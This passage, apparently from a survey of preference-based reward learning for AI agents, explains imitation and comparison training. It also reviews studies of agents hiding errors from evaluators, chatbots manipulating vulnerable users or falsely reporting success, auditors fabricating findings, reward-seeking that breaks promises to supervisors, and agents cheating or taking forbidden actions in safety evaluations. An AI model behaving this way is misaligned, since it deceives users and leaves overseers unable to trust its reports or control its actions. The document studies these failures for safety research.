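The broad imitation in the first step made the agent more robust. An agent trained only on the 300 successful runs failed about 20% of the time, twice as often as the one also trained on general play. When the agent trained only on successful runs missed a pad, it kept running into the wall behind the pad. The other agent sometimes turned around and tried again, which none of the 300 runs showed.

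The recipe worked for the left pad, but for the right pad it initially reached only about 40% success after a day of training. Of the runs in which the imitation-trained agent had reached the right pad, only 1% began at the two starting points on the right. From those points, the agent almost never did anything that the reward model could reinforce. Jelley and colleagues solved this by adding a step before reinforcement learning, in which the agent imitated the 20% of its runs that the reward model scored highest. The final agents reached the chosen pad, left or right, in nearly every run.

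Imitating a few good runs saves labelling time because it produces more runs worth comparing, but it also narrows what the agent tries. When the researchers skipped that step and trained the more varied base agent, the results for left and right were more even, but the agent learned more slowly and its final success rate was lower.

The test was easy in that a program supplied the labels and the result plainly showed whether a run was good. Giving one reward to a ten-second run also treats it as a single decision, like a chat reply. The study shows that the recipe can work for an agent that sees and moves, but not that it can handle runs with a hundred consequential steps.

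### Many signals, one hidden reward

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a common way to interpret comparisons, demonstrations and other kinds of feedback. They treat each one as a choice c from a set of options C. Each option stands for one or more trajectories, and people are more likely to choose options whose trajectories have a higher return under the reward they have in mind:

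$$P(c\mid R,C)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\psi(c)}[R(\tau)]\big)}{\sum_{c'\in C}\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\psi(c')}[R(\tau)]\big)}$$

The function ψ, called the grounding, gives the trajectories that an option stands for. Here β measures how reliably the person picks the best option, so it is not the β in DPO. If the options are two trajectories and β is 1, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model.

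Suppose the laptop agent considers three possible runs: asking and then deleting caches, deleting the photos, and doing nothing. It starts with three equally likely theories about what the user values. The table shows how likely each theory becomes after different kinds of feedback, with β = 1.

| What the user values | Returns (ask, delete photos, do nothing) | After a comparison | After a demonstration | After both |
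|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space and photos | 1, −1, 0 | 39% | 43% | 48% |
| Space only | 1, 1, 0 | 22% | 27% | 17% |
| Photos only | 0, −2, 0 | 39% | 30% | 34% |

In the comparison, the user rejects the run that deletes the photos and prefers the run that asks. Both runs free 5 GB, so this choice does not show whether the user wants more space, and two theories remain tied. In the demonstration, the user deletes the caches and keeps the photos. They could have left the laptop alone, so their choice is also evidence that they want the space. The last column is the product of the two probabilities, which assumes that the signals are independent once the reward is known.

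When inverse reinforcement learning uses demonstrations of a real task, the person's options are all the runs they could have performed, and the learner has to guess what these were. If the person frees disk space by deleting old films because they have never heard of cache files, a learner that assumes they considered deleting the caches will wrongly conclude that they would rather lose the films than the caches.

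The meaning of a rating depends on what the person expected. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded or punished an agent according to whether it did better or worse than they had expected. They therefore treat a bad rating as a preference for the expected run over the actual one. Suppose the user gives a bad rating to the run that deletes the photos. If they expected the agent to ask first, a user who values only space would give this rating 50% of the time, because both runs free the same amount. If they expected the agent to do nothing, such a user would give it 27% of the time, so the rating is stronger evidence that the photos matter. The learner usually cannot observe which run the user expected.

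When a user edits the agent's work, the edited version is presumably better than the original. Jeon and colleagues treat the edit as a comparison between the two versions, whereas the earlier work they discuss treated the edited version as a demonstration. The difference matters when people edit hastily. Suppose the agent lists the files it plans to delete, and the user crosses out the photos but overlooks the thesis. The edit shows only that the new list is better than the old one if we treat it as a comparison, but it suggests that the user wants to delete the thesis if we treat it as a demonstration. Interventions and spoken corrections fit the same formula, with different sets of options.

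Scores for reasoning steps, such as the lines of a proof, need a slightly different model because a good step may earn no reward by itself. Jeon and colleagues let an option be a single action and replace the return with the action's long-term value Q\*. A high score then means that the reader expects the step to lead to a good result. They also suggest asking people to pick the best stretch of a given length from a run, so the options are all the stretches of that length. Feedback on steps or stretches, like comparisons of single decisions, can miss problems that are visible only in the whole run. *IQuest-Q1* restricts its extra rewards for parts of a long run to measurable progress, which would leave out whether a question was worth asking.

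Some evidence of what people want requires no feedback. If a carpet looks untouched beside a worn path, people have probably been avoiding it, and a robot should too. Similarly, a photo archive carefully sorted by year suggests that the laptop's owner values it. A hand-written reward can also count as evidence, because the developer chose it. A developer who rewards free disk space may have tested the agent only on laptops without photos, where this reward produced good behaviour. The agent can then treat the reward as evidence of what the developer wanted instead of following it literally.

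The formula still requires a correct model of people. Jeon and colleagues warn that an agent with a wrong model could infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand. Most of their groundings also assume that people judge behavior by its return, which Knox and colleagues' experiments call into question.

### When to combine demonstrations and comparisons

Demonstrations are most useful when the agent would otherwise never reach the situations that people need to compare. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) tested demonstrations combined with comparisons on nine games. The agent first imitated an expert player, then trained on a reward model learned from comparisons of clips lasting about 1.7 seconds. In most experiments, a program using the game's score supplied the preference labels.

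With comparisons alone, the agent made no progress in *Montezuma's Revenge* or *Private Eye*, where a player has to do many things right before scoring. Adding demonstrations helped greatly in both games, and in *Hero* and *Q\*bert*. In *Q\*bert*, an agent with demonstrations and 1,100 labels did better than one with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. A fifth of the demonstration recordings, usually a single game, was enough for a significant improvement. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

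About 1,000 comparisons were enough for the agent to outperform the imitation-trained agent in seven of the nine games. In *Pong* and *Enduro*, it also did better than people, which it could not have done by imitating a human player, even perfectly.

But the quality of the demonstrations matters. The expert was relatively poor at *Enduro*, and adding those recordings made the agent worse. Ibarz and colleagues also tried labelling clips from the expert as better than clips from the early agent, which produced extra pairs without any human work. This helped in the three games that were hardest to explore but hurt in *Breakout*, where the expert had not used the best strategy, which is to send the ball through a gap so that it bounces behind the wall.

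Jeon and colleagues later had an algorithm request the kind of feedback with the highest expected information gain. In their simulations, demonstrations were best at the start, when the agent had little information about the reward, and comparisons were best later, for refining the reward estimate. Experiments with language-model agents fit this pattern. ETO did badly without expert runs, and Agentic-DPO produced no usable tool calls without first being trained by imitation.

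### What carries over between settings

Training agents first by imitation and then on comparisons has worked for chatbots, Atari games, *Bleeding Edge* and agents that use tools. Building the reward model from the agent's own network is less dependable. It worked for InstructGPT and *Bleeding Edge*, but Ibarz and colleagues found no significant benefit from sharing weights between the agent and the reward model in Atari. Their networks had not first learned from a large and varied set of recordings, which may explain the difference.

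Whether training needs a penalty for leaving the reference policy also depends on the setting. InstructGPT's training used one to stop the model from over-optimizing the learned reward. Jelley and colleagues found it unnecessary, probably because they trained only the last layer, which already limited how far the agent could change.

Good behaviour in conversation does not reliably carry over to actions. Despite its chat training, GPT-4o refused none of the harmful agent tasks in the MOSAIC tests until the researchers gave it safety instructions and a refusal tool. Newer training recipes could leave a similar gap if they check only outcomes in the agent stages and compare only chat replies in the preference stage. Neither stage would then penalize the laptop agent for deleting the photos.

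## Where trained behaviour departs from what people intended

A preference label records what a judge thought of a run, and training makes the agent better at producing runs the judge will prefer. Usually this also makes it better at the task. But the agent can learn to score well without doing the task better when the judge misses something, when the agent can sway the judge, or when a reward model scores behaviour that its labels didn't cover.

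### When the judge sees only part of the run

When an agent runs commands, people can't see much of what it does. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when people label such runs. In its main example, an agent installs software and the evaluator reads only the log. The agent can add a few characters to a command to discard error messages before they reach the log.

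Hiding an error can win a comparison, as an example with invented numbers shows. If the log doesn't mention the installation, the evaluator estimates a 25% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 75% chance that it never tried.

| What happened | What the log shows | True return | Return the evaluator expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation succeeded | Success | 5 | 5 |
| It failed and the agent left the error visible | Error | −2 | −2 |
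| It failed and the agent hid the error | Nothing | −4 | −1 |
| The agent skipped it | Nothing | 0 | −1 |

The hidden failure is the worst outcome because the user carries on with broken software. But under the Bradley-Terry model, the evaluator prefers it to the visible failure 73% of the time. If the evaluator could see both runs in full, that would fall to 12%.

Suppose the installation works half the time. An agent that leaves errors visible has an average return of 1.5, and the evaluator estimates it correctly. An agent that hides errors has a true average of 0.5, but the evaluator estimates 2, so training favours hiding them. If the evaluator put the chance of a hidden failure above 50%, they would rate silence below an error message, and the incentive to hide errors would disappear.

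In general, a reward model trained on such labels learns the return that the evaluator expects:

$$R_{\text{obs}}(\tau)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau'\sim B(\cdot\mid o(\tau))}\big[R(\tau')\big]$$

Here o(τ) is the part of the run that the evaluator sees, and B is their belief about what really happened. Lang and colleagues define two faults by comparing a policy with the best one. In deceptive inflation, the policy looks better to the evaluator than the best policy does, and the evaluator overestimates its runs by more on average. In overjustification, the evaluator underestimates the policy by less, but the policy earns a lower true return. For example, if the evaluator suspects that a quiet agent has done nothing, the agent may fill the log with unwanted progress messages.

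Lang and colleagues compare a policy that looks optimal but isn't with an optimal policy that looks worse. They prove that the first must have at least one of these faults relative to the second if the run fully determines what the evaluator sees. The result also covers DPO, which fits its policy to the same labels.

One remedy is to build the evaluator's limited view into the reward model. Lang and colleagues tried this on four versions of their installation examples, using a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they knew. Standard training found the best policy in none of them, and the corrected training found it in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the labels there fit several different returns. In the fourth version, a successful installation left the same log whether or not the agent had suppressed errors, so no number of labels could show whether the evaluator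 minded the suppression.

The method also requires knowing what people believe about the parts they didn't see. It is simpler to show the judge more, as Mohammadi did in the customer-support tests. For long runs, where nobody can read everything, Lang and colleagues suggest mixing a few full inspections with many partial ones, or letting the evaluator question the agent about what matters. The second idea depends on getting honest answers, which is an unsolved problem.

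### When the agent can influence the person

An agent can hide errors from the person judging it, and if it talks to that person, it can also flatter them or change their mind. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a chatbot learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings given by the people it talks to.

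Training started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and a second language model rated the conversations as those users might. The best-rated conversations became positive examples and the worst-rated ones negative examples for KTO, which doesn't need paired examples. The updated model then started the next round.

| Setting | What these users reward | What the model learned |
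|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as returning to drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a ticket with a faulty tool | Not hearing about an error | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A good short-term experience after doing it | To leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with extreme views |

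The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model rarely showed it outside some of the advice conversations. The booking task most resembles an agent's work. The user can't see the tool calls, so a false report of success gets a good rating, at least until the user discovers that the booking failed.

In these tests every user rewarded the wrong thing, which is unrealistic for therapy-style chat. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated that test with a mixed population, in which most users rated sensibly and a minority rewarded harmful encouragement. The descriptions of the minority suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement while treating everyone else properly. It still did so when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

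Sensible ratings from 98% of users may not stop a policy from encouraging the other 2%, because the policy chooses its action according to the history, which includes clues about the user. If the model can tell the two groups apart, encouraging one doesn't lower the other group's ratings, so treating them differently produces the highest average rating. Useful personalization works the same way.

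The researchers tried two kinds of safeguard:

- **More safety training.** They mixed standard safety data into every round. This barely reduced the harm, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. It did improve scores on public tests for flattery and toxic language, so the model looked safer than it was. The model that targeted 2% of users scored the same on these tests as the original model.
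- **Filtering.** GPT-4o mini read the conversations and removed harmful ones before training. This often helped, but no version worked well everywhere. In the booking task, it stopped the model from lying about success, and the model learned to discourage the user from booking instead, for example by questioning the weather at the destination. Using the removed conversations as negative examples was not a reliable fix either.

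In the booking and advice tasks, the filter missed much of the subtle manipulation. In the therapy and political tasks, it removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that passed the filter.

*Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) found a similar problem in imitation training. It traced unwanted behaviour in a Gemini model, including blackmail in a contrived test, to the model that had written its training examples. For some small sets of prompts, removing the examples did not remove the behaviour, but replacing the responses with ones from a different model did. This suggests replacing bad runs with good ones where possible, rather than only deleting them.

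No real people took part in Williams and colleagues' experiments, so the 2% result shows what training can do if such users exist, not how common they are. The results come from exchanges of one or two turns because the researchers couldn't train the model well on conversations of up to ten. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on feedback led models to mislead real annotators about facts and code.

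An agent is less likely to learn to exploit its raters' weaknesses when the preference labels come from a third party than when users rate it. It usually has no information about the annotator who will compare its runs, so it can exploit only weaknesses that most annotators share. Collecting ratings later also helps. If an agent falsely claims to have booked a trip, a user who rates it after the departure date would know that the claim was false.

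### When a reward model meets unfamiliar behaviour

Even honest labels from a well-informed judge cover only some of what an agent might do. A reward model estimates scores for the rest, and reinforcement learning trains the agent towards whatever behaviour scores highest, including behaviour whose score is an overestimate. McKinney and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a chatbot's reward model was less accurate on the replies it scored highest.

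Errors in a reward model may go unnoticed while an agent trains alongside it, because new labels correct them as they appear. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) used a stricter test, which Ibarz and colleagues had tried briefly in their Atari work. After ordinary training, they froze the reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. If the reward model had captured the task, the new agent should have done about as well as the first.

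The experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with a program supplying the preference labels. It varied how much the first agent practised between rounds of labelling, from 1 million steps in total to 8 million, while keeping the number of labels the same. More practice made the first agent better and the second agent worse.

The researchers think this happens because an agent with more practice soon runs well, so most of the labelled clips show good running. The reward model then has little information about how to get from falling over to running, which a new agent has to learn. The Pong agents described earlier had the opposite problem, since their labels covered only a beginner's play. A reward model for training new agents therefore needs labels from the whole course of learning. The HalfCheetah trend did not appear in the researchers' simpler grid environments, so it may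 depend on the task.

One of those grids had two rooms joined by a doorway, and the agent earned reward for staying in the inner room. The first agent rarely went into the outer room, so few labels covered it, and some reward models gave high scores to locations there. Many of the new agents did much worse than the first agent when the reward model was a single network, and some earned almost no reward. Every new agent did at least as well as the first when the reward model was the average of five networks.

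Averaging helps because the networks make different mistakes. Suppose the inner room scores 2, and 1,000 unfamiliar places are worth 0 but each network's scores for them have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, one network's highest score for an unfamiliar place will typically be about 3.2, so the new agent goes there. Averaging five networks reduces this to about 1.4, and the agent stays in the inner room. Averaging does not correct mistakes that all five networks share, such as overestimating a run whose errors no evaluator saw.

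McKinney and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who only wants the first agent can discard the reward model. The fragility matters when a developer reuses old preference data to train a new or more capable agent.

AI judges that score runs directly can also fail when agents are trained on their scores. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026), the agent was an auditor, a language model that questions another model to find out whether it has a hidden fault. The researchers first rewarded each investigation separately, either for how concerning its findings were or for correctly identifying a fault they had planted. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established.

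The researchers then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model in the same scenario, which proved harder to game. But the auditor also needed practice on models with no planted fault to avoid false alarms. If every model has a fault, an auditor never loses by reporting one, and comparing two investigations won't discourage it from doing so. An auditor built on the small Haiku 4.5 model, with half of its training on fault-free models, scored 72.7 for audit quality and rarely raised a false alarm. The much larger Opus 4.6 scored 68.0.

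This is evidence for pairwise labels, but comparing outputs did not remove the need to choose the right tasks. Style also sways judges more easily when they compare outputs, as Tripathi and colleagues found with chatbot replies.

### When the agent aims at the grader

In all these cases the agent could have picked up habits that happened to score well. It could also learn a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. A grader here is any process that scores the agent, such as a set of software tests, a reward model or an AI judge.

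When the grader rewards what people want, preference labels cannot show whether an agent is seeking reward. If one laptop agent asks about the photos because the user would want it to, and another asks because the grader rewards asking, their trajectories are identical and get the same labels. The two agents would behave differently only if the grader rewarded something other than what the user wanted.

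Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, created such conflicts artificially. They trained a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts stating, for example, that OpenAI's code grader rewards one style of programming and users prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed, then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks. Because models often recognize prompts containing this kind of information as tests, the researchers used training instead, though prompting would have been easier.

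Let p₁ be how often the model uses a style when the documents say that the grader favours it and users don't, and p₂ how often it does so when the preferences are reversed. The measure of reward-seeking is

$$\Delta=\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

A positive value means the model followed the grader's taste rather than the users'. Using both copies cancels out the effect of any existing preference the model had for the style. It also rules out the explanation that the model inferred the users' taste from the grader's, because the documents state that the two conflict.

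To check the measure, the researchers trained three models: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The measure identified the right target in most tests, but the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. The researchers think its training had not fully overcome the original model's leaning.

They then applied the measure to four saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from one reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 programming tests, later copies sided more with the grader against users, leadership and a made-up European law. Their behaviour in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed much less. Of the four tests the researchers examined most closely, two showed a clear rise and two showed mixed results.

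Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but then needed that tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Documents say the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Documents say the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants the task finished | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
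| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.21 |

Changing the documents multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 in the late copy and about 2 in the early copy. The late copy had already broken the promise about as often before it was trained on any documents. So the striking change was that it became mostly honest when the documents said the grader rewarded honesty, even though they also said the company's leadership wanted the opposite. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

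The variety of tasks in training may explain this behaviour. Suppose an agent trains on 20 kinds of task, each with its own good habits. A habit that suits one kind of task is reinforced only there, but working out what the grader wants helps in all 20. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, sufficiently varied training makes reasoning about reward dominant, even when it is rare at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring such pressures during training, so that researchers can test explanations like this one quantitatively.

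*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the o3 experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on outcome checks, and did not find the effect. This was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning does not always have this effect.

Developers can also reward good conduct directly. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for showing beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The improvements extended to subjects outside the training and persisted under adversarial pressure. These results are encouraging, but a capable reward-seeker could also do well on such tests if it could tell what they measured. Repeating Højmark and colleagues' experiment on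 these models would help to distinguish beneficial traits from reward-seeking.

Records of cheating show that the problem also occurs outside artificial conflicts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to read agents' trajectories from its evaluations and flag any action that broke the rules or went outside the task's scope. Nobody had prompted the agents to cheat, and the counts are probably too low because the monitor misses some cases. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that this happened with every frontier model tested on cybersecurity tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out forbidden actions after raising concerns about them.

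An agent might break a rule to finish the user's task or to satisfy the grader, so the violation alone does not show its motive. Some cases do suggest that the agent was trying to satisfy the grader. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests.

The evidence from o3 and these evaluations is about reward in general, because the graders were mostly programs that checked results. It is weak evidence of how strongly preference labels produce the same tendency. However, the same reasoning applies to a judge that compares trajectories, as in MOSAIC, if the agent can learn what that judge prefers.

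### When people want different things

The Bradley-Terry model treats all labels as coming from one person with one set of scores. InstructGPT's contractors often disagreed, and such disagreement can reflect different values rather than mistakes.

Suppose 70% of laptop users would slightly prefer the agent to delete old photos without asking, because it saves them a minute, which they value at 1 point. The other 30% would lose pictures they care about and be 10 points worse off. If everyone's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, 73% of the first group's labels favour deletion and almost none of the second group's do, so deletion gets 51% of all labels. A reward model trained on these labels gives deletion a slightly higher score, and the agent learns to delete, although this leaves users 2.3 points worse off on average.

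Training can favour a run that 51% of labels prefer, even when the people who prefer the other run would lose a great deal. Each label records only which run someone chose. A person with a strong preference can do no more than choose the same run every time, so their preference counts for little more than a moderate one. More labels from the same population would make the 51% more precise, but they wouldn't show how much anyone would lose.

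The pooled result would also look the same if nobody cared much either way, because about half the labels would favour each run. To tell the two situations apart, a developer could show the same pair to the same people twice. Indifferent people would often change their answers, while people with strong and opposite views would repeat theirs. This works only if the dataset records who gave each label. Lang and colleagues cite several studies of what happens when the learning algorithm lacks such information about the labellers.

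Developers can avoid some of the disagreement among judges by writing a policy for them to follow, but the people who write the policy then decide for everyone else. Developers can also let the agent adapt to each user, so that it asks those who keep family photos and deletes freely for those who don't. The agent then has to infer what kind of person each user is, and this kind of inference also allowed Williams and colleagues' chatbot to single out vulnerable users. Asking every user before deleting avoids both problems and takes most users an extra minute, but pooled comparisons would train the agent not to ask.
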